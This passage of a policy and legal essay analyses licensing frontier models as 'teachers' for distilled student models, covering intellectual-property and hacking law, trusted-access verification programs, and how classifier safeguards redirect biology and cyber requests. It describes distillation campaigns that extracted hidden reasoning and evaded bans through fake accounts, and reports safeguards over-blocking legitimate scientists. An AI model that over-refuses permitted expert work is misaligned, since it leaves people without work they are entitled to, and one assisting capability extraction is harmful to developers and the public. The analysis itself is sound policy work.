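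Two better-known copyright cases help developers less than they might seem to. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* reports that an appeals court ruled against ROSS, which had trained a legal search tool on material derived from a rival's case summaries. But people had written those summaries, and the court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the court held that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) concludes that courts may judge training separately from how a company acquired and kept its material. The customer in a teacher licence acquired the outputs lawfully, so the ruling on pirated copies is less useful to the developer.

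The customer might argue that the restriction violates antitrust law. In *Crowder v. LinkedIn* (2024), a court let a case proceed on the allegation that LinkedIn had offered access to its data service only to companies that promised not to compete. No court has yet decided whether such conditions are illegal. In California, *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020) would require the customer to show that the restriction harmed competition overall. Under that test, an exclusion for work that makes pathogens more dangerous should be easy to defend. An exclusion for all security work would be harder to defend if the developer sells its own security model.

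Trade secret law protects information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret, so it is a poor fit for a model's ordinary answers. *Compulife v. Newman* may support a claim over answers collected in bulk. The defendants had hired someone to copy 43 million insurance quotes from a public website, and the court held that using a bot to collect so much data could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote. Sokhansanj doubts that this reasoning extends to distillation, because the case also involved a private database and claims of copied software code. Toner thinks that recreating a competitor's training data might qualify. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concedes that treating extracted capabilities as a trade secret would be a novel interpretation.

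A teacher licence can include material that is actually secret. Sokhansanj accepts that the analysis would change if a distiller obtained full reasoning traces or token probabilities, but wrote in July that there was no evidence of this. OpenAI's account of that month's campaign shows that distillers have since extracted hidden reasoning, and a licensed customer may simply receive it. If the customer receives it under a duty of confidentiality and then leaks it, the developer has a much more conventional trade secret case.

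The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, is the least useful against a licensee. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't break this law by using authorized access for an improper purpose. A customer with a valid account therefore doesn't break it by training on prohibited outputs. The customer might break it by returning through false accounts after the developer revoked its access. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld convictions of people who had used others' credentials to get past a website's login. A private claim also requires at least $5,000 of loss, and courts disagree about what counts as loss. Because the law concerns access to a computer, it doesn't cover what the customer does with a student on its own machines.

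### Negotiated licences and outside buyers

The court in *Bright Data* said that its concern about standard terms didn't extend to contracts negotiated at arm's length by sophisticated parties. A licence that a drug company's lawyers have revised is much less like a private copyright law imposed on everyone. It can also identify the confidential material, set the damages for a breach in advance and give the developer audit rights, none of which a click-through agreement does well.

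The developer has these advantages only against those who signed the contract. Suppose a licensed security company sells its stored outputs to a data broker, and a start-up buys them to train its own student. The developer can sue the security company, but the start-up never agreed to anything. Tiwari and Variant both identify this as a basic limit of contract law. A flow-down clause, which requires each seller to pass the restriction on to its buyer, helps only if every seller does so.

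The developer might still have a claim if the start-up knew it lacked permission. Persuading someone to break a duty of secrecy counts as improper means under trade secret law. The judge in Reddit's case also allowed a claim that Anthropic had interfered with a contract, because Reddit alleged that Anthropic kept scraping after being told it lacked permission. A developer that discovers a resale should therefore notify the buyer promptly. But a buyer who acquired ordinary answers in good faith may owe the developer nothing. Two bills in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act and the BLADE Act, wouldn't change this for an American start-up, because they cover only foreign adversaries and similar entities.

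### Remedies and deterrence

If the developer wins a lawsuit, it may receive money, and a court may order the customer to delete the student and stop selling it. Neither remedy can retrieve published weights. Strangers may have copied them within hours, and most of those people have no agreement with the developer. Testing before deployment, keeping the student on a hosted platform and withholding the weights can prevent this damage, whereas a lawsuit usually begins after it. A large payment agreed in advance may still discourage a careless customer, but it would do little to stop a thief or a company about to go bankrupt.

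RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (September 2026) applies a similar argument about incentives to the whole industry. It concludes that technical measures alone are unlikely to deter distillation, because distillation would remain attractive even if it became more expensive or produced noticeably worse students, and suggests that broader policy tools might be needed. IAPS agrees that detection without credible enforcement won't change much. It proposes that the American government consider trade restrictions and sanctions against companies that distil without permission, and that a federal agency explore minimum standards for defending models.

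Technical measures and a contract should deter a licensed customer more than they deter an anonymous distiller abroad, because the customer has a product to protect and a supplier it wants to keep. They should deter a customer less if it expects to make more from selling the student than from keeping the licence.

Sokhansanj, whose article the legal research institute LawAI republished, wants enforcement to target illegitimate access. He wants the government to help developers share information about fraudulent accounts, protect them from antitrust claims for doing so, and help build hacking cases against people who evade bans. He opposes new property rights in outputs because he thinks they would do more to protect AI companies from competition than to protect the public. An article in War on the Rocks similarly supports sanctions for industrial-scale fraud but not for distillation itself.

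This is a sensible way to treat companies that hide behind thousands of fake accounts, and it leaves ordinary research alone. But it gives a licensor little help, because a licensed customer's access is legitimate from the start. If the customer trains on forbidden outputs, the developer can enforce its contract and perhaps bring a trade secret claim. If the customer trains only on permitted outputs and still ends up with a dangerous student, there may be no breach unless the licence limits what the student can do. Sokhansanj proposes that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation investigate how far distillation spreads dangerous abilities.

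Any exclusion also becomes less effective over time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how reproducing a capability tends to become cheaper after a frontier developer has demonstrated it, as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. More people then have reason to acquire it. Even if a developer keeps a capability out of its customers' students, others may still develop it independently, and no claim against a customer could prevent that.

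## Customers who need the withheld capabilities

A biology or cyber exclusion barely affects a phone maker, but some customers work mainly inside the excluded area. A company that makes a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives this example and also cites captopril, a blood-pressure drug. Scientists developed it by isolating the parts of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash, and a model that won't discuss the venom can't help much with that work.

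Drug developers also want models to design molecules. Many medicines work by attaching to a particular protein, and a laboratory normally makes and tests many candidates to find a few that attach. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that nearly 50% of the candidates that Claude Mythos 5.1 designed for 12 proteins attached to their targets, while 10 to 15% is typical. Two outside organisations did the laboratory tests. At those rates, a company that wants five candidates that attach has to make about 10 instead of 33 to 50. One of the targets was a surface protein of the Nipah virus, and a broad virology exclusion would stop a customer from using the model for that kind of design work.

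Biosecurity laboratories need to know what makes a pathogen dangerous so that they can recognise dangerous ones. The British government is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which reprints the announcement, OpenAI will give the lab £100 million in computing and model credits, as well as access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic promised up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support.

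Security vendors have a similar problem. Their scanners report long lists of flaws, and customers want to know which ones an intruder could exploit. SecurityBrief US quotes an executive whose teams now have special access to Claude and can reason about attacks "with the same depth an adversary would". Operators of power grids, aircraft systems and payment networks want to analyze their own equipment the same way before an attacker does.

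### When a customer needs its own student

Many of these customers could call the hosted teacher instead of training a student. Suppose 50 vaccine scientists each ask 20 questions a day, with 5,000 tokens of background per question and 2,000 tokens per answer. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices from $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for the company's strongest biology and cyber model. The team would pay about $120 a day, so training a student to save money would make little sense. Their questions are also varied, which suits a large general model.

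A vendor's malware detector, by contrast, might check a million files a day. At 5,000 tokens per file and 100 per verdict, the same prices come to $44,000 a day, or about $16 million a year. The detector also has to decide before the user opens the file. A small student that returns only a label would be much cheaper and probably fast enough.

Some customers can't connect to a hosted model, so they can only use one that runs on their own machines. For example, a power company may keep its control systems off the internet so that intruders can't reach them, and a biodefence laboratory may work on an isolated network.

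Confidentiality is a weaker reason than it used to be. Anthropic keeps traffic to its Mythos models for 30 days by default, which could worry a drug company with unpublished research. But Anthropic is introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls and by default leaves any human review to the customer. The prompts still have to reach the model, so the system doesn't help a company whose contracts forbid sending certain data outside its own buildings.

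### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 is the clearest public example of a developer withholding capabilities from most customers while supplying them to a few. Anthropic described the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, but when classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards for Mythos 5 and supplied it to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. It also planned a biology version for selected researchers that would keep the cyber safeguards.

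Anthropic admitted from the start that its safeguards would block too much. To release the model quickly, it had made them "stricter than would be ideal" and routed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. In August it went further, saying it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported an immediate backlash from AI researchers.

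Anthropic said at launch that safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes requests the safeguards were right to stop, so it doesn't measure wrongful refusals. It is also an average over all users, so it can hide how often a small group is affected. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 sessions belong to working biologists. If all of those triggered a fallback and no others did, the overall rate would be 1%, well under 5%, but the biologists would have lost the use of the model in every session.

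Anthropic then made its safeguards more precise:

| Change | What Anthropic measured | What the safeguards still redirected |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, August 2026 | About 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks | Virology, toxicology, molecular design and other professional research |
| Cyber, September 2026 | About 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool | Penetration testing, writing exploits, and searching compiled programs for flaws |

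Neither percentage gives the share of legitimate requests that Anthropic still blocks. The cyber reduction also comes partly from a change of policy, since Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software flaws and Fable 5 was not. That change helps defenders, but the 60% reduction doesn't mean the classifier makes 60% fewer mistakes.

A bigger difficulty is that blocking a legitimate expert doesn't count as a mistake. Anthropic's classifier sorts requests by subject, without information about who is asking. When a vaccine scientist asks about virology and the system sends her question to a weaker model, the classifier is working as designed. Reducing false positives helps a patient who wants to understand a blood test, but it doesn't help the scientist. Her rate of unwanted fallbacks on Fable 5 may be close to 100%, and no published test of Fable 5 measures it. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol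 answered 99% of safe biology prompts, but that doesn't measure it either, because the scientist's prompts wouldn't all count as safe.

Anthropic's benchmark results give a rough idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance for everyone else. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. On a test of scientific research, the newer Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes that gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. So the safeguards can lower scores on ordinary programming tasks by several points, perhaps because routine work on servers and networks resembles an attack.

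Switching to a weaker model is much better than a refusal for someone in the middle of a conversation. If a developer did the same in a teacher licence, the customer would train on the strong model's answers for most subjects and the weaker model's answers near the excluded ones. This could be a reasonable compromise. On a protein-design test, Anthropic reports 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 82.6% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards, so a drug company would lose little by learning from Opus 5.5. The gap is wider on a cyber test, at 76.3% against 67.6%. But the weaker teacher is safer only to the extent that it is less capable, and a model that scores 82.6% on protein design could still do harm.

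### How trusted access works

Trusted access is a scheme that gives verified users capabilities that a developer withholds from everyone else. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, illustrates the reasoning behind it with a question about which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer needs the answer, and so might someone who wants a virus to escape immunity. A developer can't tell from the wording which of them is asking, and anyone can invent an explanation in the chat. Wybitul therefore proposed that developers sort sensitive outputs into categories and require evidence from outside the conversation for each one. Basic biology would be open to all, common laboratory protocols would need an identity check, and detailed knowledge of viral surface proteins would need a biosafety certificate.

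Wybitul argued that offering verification can help users whose requests the developer would otherwise refuse and can't leave them worse off, because they can verify themselves or accept the same refusal. If the developer also demands verification for answers it used to give freely, some legitimate users lose out. Wybitul estimated that even a crude system covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. That average has the same weakness as Anthropic's 5%, since the system would constantly cover a virologist's questions, although she would have to verify herself only once. The proposal is conceptual, and Wybitul didn't test it.

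Current cyber schemes work much as he suggested. Suppose a small firm whose clients pay it to break into their systems wants help writing exploits. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) offers three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a flaw is real. Red Team Access, which the firm needs, adds authorised break-ins and exploit development. Specialized Access covers high-risk tests of systems such as power grids.

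One of the firm's administrators applies, giving its legal name, address and registration number and proof of her own identity. The firm must then show that it does this work. A recognised testing accreditation is enough. Without one, the firm needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a recent contract, report or client reference. It must also attest to security measures, including background checks, company-controlled devices and phishing-resistant logins. Anthropic aims to decide in two weeks but says reviews are taking longer. If the firm qualifies for Defense Access, it can use that in the meantime.

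After approval, the administrator turns on the new abilities for a chosen group of up to 75 people. Anthropic relaxes only its cyber safeguards, so the restrictions on virology questions stay the same. It still forbids some cyber activities in every tier, including extortion and destroying data on a mass scale. Anthropic normally retains the firm's traffic to look for misuse. If it sees activity that breaks its policies, it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. A firm that Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days.

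OpenAI launched its scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI's contract addendum covers the legal consequences in more detail than Anthropic's page does. The customer promises that its application is accurate and that it will report any changes. Only its own staff may use the access, and only for approved defensive work. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund. If a third party sues OpenAI because the customer broke the addendum, the customer has to pay, and the usual limits on its liability don't apply.

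Both companies have been slower to give customers access to biological capabilities. OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program admits select institutions that already have a service agreement. These institutions request an application through their account representative. Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government, had enrolled its first participants by September, and now accepts applications from researchers.

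| Scheme | Who can apply | What the developer considers | What stays out of bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber | Individuals and organisations | Identity, intended use, risk, benefit to wider security | Unauthorised attacks, and reselling access without consent |
| Anthropic, cyber | Individuals for the lowest tier, organisations for all three | Identity, security measures, proof of offensive work for the higher tiers | Extortion, mass destruction of data, and client work without separate approval |
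| OpenAI, life sciences | Select institutions with a service agreement | Biosafety, security measures, intended use | Help with weapons or other acute risks |
| Anthropic, life sciences | Life-science professionals | Whether the applicant does professional research and development | Everything that its other safeguards cover, including cyber |

### The missing right to train

As the companies describe them, none of these schemes gives customers the right to train a model on what they receive. A customer that wants to train its own student model on restricted answers therefore needs one permission to see them and another to train on them.

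OpenAI's addendum is part of its ordinary services agreement, so the ban on developing competing models still applies. The addendum also forbids customers from sharing the capabilities with third parties, or selling them, without written consent. A security vendor that distilled the capabilities into a student model and sold it would have trouble arguing that it had not sold the capabilities. OpenAI's stricter terms for government work prohibit commercial product development, resale and embedding altogether.

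Anthropic's rules for client work lead to a similar result. A security firm can use Claude to test a client's systems if its own staff run the model and review what the client receives. Since October, Anthropic has also accepted applications for defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output, but it doesn't yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts. A hospital that gets a student from a vendor would normally be able to write its own prompts. Anthropic wrote these rules for products that call Claude, and they don't mention students, but it would be strange if a vendor could give a client more freedom by copying the capability into a student than by building a product that calls Claude.

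Anthropic's distillation safeguard is a further obstacle. The company's cyber and life-science programs each change only the safeguards for their own field, so the system might still treat an approved laboratory as a distiller if it asked for 50,000 virology explanations to train on. A developer that wanted to allow the training would have to change the distillation safeguard too.

These schemes depend on checking the person who asks, but anyone who can run a student model can get answers from it. A developer that approves such training is therefore trusting the customer both to use the student responsibly and to vet anyone else who uses it.

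### When access stops

On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, Anthropic disabled both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in response to a US government directive. It restored them on 1 July. ERP Today's *life sciences AI* describes the measure as an export ban tied to cybersecurity concerns, and reports that Mythos 5 remained restricted to approved American organisations after the government lifted the ban.

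Customers who depended on the hosted models had no say in this and little time to prepare. A vaccine team could have switched to another model, and for most research 19 days is an inconvenience. But losing its best tool for a day could be serious for a company responding to a break-in.

During the June suspension, a student running on the customer's own machines would have kept working, which is a strong reason for a hospital or a power company to own one. The developer could have switched off a student hosted on its own platform, but a directive against the teacher wouldn't necessarily require that. Public accounts of the suspension don't mention students.

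What should happen to the student depends on why the teacher was suspended. If someone has found a way around the teacher's classifiers, the student is no more dangerous than before, because it never had those classifiers. If tests show that the teacher is more capable than the developer thought, the student needs a new test, because it may have gained some of the extra ability. If the government has decided that certain countries shouldn't have the capability, the student's location matters, and sending an updated copy to a foreign subsidiary might break the rules. The licence should cover these cases. It should also set out what happens to a half-trained student, for example by letting the customer finish the training with a weaker teacher.

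### Competition and fairness

Critics reasonably suspect that safety restrictions also protect the developer's business. From September, Anthropic used Mythos 5.1 to run Claude Security, its own product for finding and repairing flaws. In October, its general cyber scheme still wasn't accepting applications from companies that wanted to build products with the same abilities. In biology, Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* carries a Reuters report that Anthropic has built a laboratory for physical experiments and bought the start-up Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock. A drug company that applies to Anthropic for access may therefore be describing its research to a future rival. OpenAI's addendum lets the company act to protect "the safety, security and integrity of the Services or its business", which is broader than safety.

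Anthropic replies that it wants to do early-stage drug work in areas that traditional companies don't find financially attractive, and a spokesperson said the laboratory isn't specifically for drug discovery. It argues that someone who distilled its models could release the copied abilities without adequate safeguards. Its restrictions also cost it sales. Fable 5 was useless for professional biology for months, even though Anthropic considers biology and medicine AI's greatest opportunity to do good. A company that cared only about revenue would be unlikely to have chosen that.

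The limits on who may see a restricted answer apply even to customers that don't compete with Anthropic, such as university laboratories, so protecting Anthropic from competition is a poor explanation for them. It is a more plausible explanation for the limits on what an approved company may sell. Anthropic can argue that it controls how Claude Security uses the model but can't control how another company's product does. It has since opened the scheme to defensive products that work in a similar way to Claude Security, which makes that argument more believable.

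The complaint that these schemes favour large institutions is stronger. OpenAI considers an applicant's ability "to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", and a large vendor can show that more easily than a town's water company. OpenAI's life-science applicants need an account representative. A big firm already has the audits, managed devices and background checks that Anthropic requires for its higher tiers, whereas a small one has to pay for them. Anthropic at first limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, but said it was working with the government to add partners abroad. Wybitul warned that requiring certificates that don't exist in every country would exclude legitimate researchers.

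An earlier version of Anthropic's page lists reasons the company might turn an organisation down: the legal environment, the risk that someone could divert the capability or compel access to it, and whether the customer mainly serves military, intelligence or police clients. These are sensible concerns, but an honest laboratory can't do much about the country it is in.

The companies have made some provision for small applicants. Individuals can apply to both cyber schemes, and Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved within three hours. The newsletter suggests that published work and a connection to a known firm made the difference, and a capable beginner may lack both. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offers 10,000 free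 or discounted subscriptions, but these don't lift the biology restrictions.

### Hosted students, narrower exclusions and independent review

A hosted student suits the malware vendor best, because the vendor mainly wants fast, cheap verdicts and doesn't need the weights. But the platform has to support the necessary checks, and not every platform does. Amazon's Bedrock, for example, can't yet handle human review of automated safety flags, so Anthropic offers its cyber program there only to customers with an exemption from data retention. A power company whose control room is offline can't use a hosted student.

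That company would gain more from a narrower exclusion. It needs a student that recognises signs of an intrusion and suggests repairs, and it can send its few questions about working exploits to the hosted teacher from an office computer. Anthropic drew a similar line when it let Fable 5.1 find flaws but not write exploits for them. Users of the hosted model benefited from that change immediately, but the owner of a student would have to collect new outputs and retrain the student to benefit. Narrowing an exclusion also lets more neighbouring material into the training data, and the chemistry experiments showed how much a student can learn from such material. The developer should therefore test a trial student before narrowing an exclusion.

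Independent vetting would help a laboratory that no developer has heard of. A national biosafety authority could confirm that the laboratory is real, handles dangerous material properly and needs the capability for its project. The laboratory then wouldn't have to show its research plans to a company that may compete with it. The US government already takes part in Anthropic's reviews for Specialized Access, but it has its own interests, and a foreign applicant may not regard it as neutral.

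An applicant should also be able to appeal to someone other than the person who refused it. Applying again after seven days helps if the first application lacked a document, but not if the developer misjudged the work. To be fair, the developer should give a reason, set a deadline and let an outside specialist review the decision. Some reasons would have to stay vague, since a detailed explanation could show an impostor what to fake.

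The reviewer could afford to be more generous about hosted access, which the developer can withdraw the same afternoon, than about a student.
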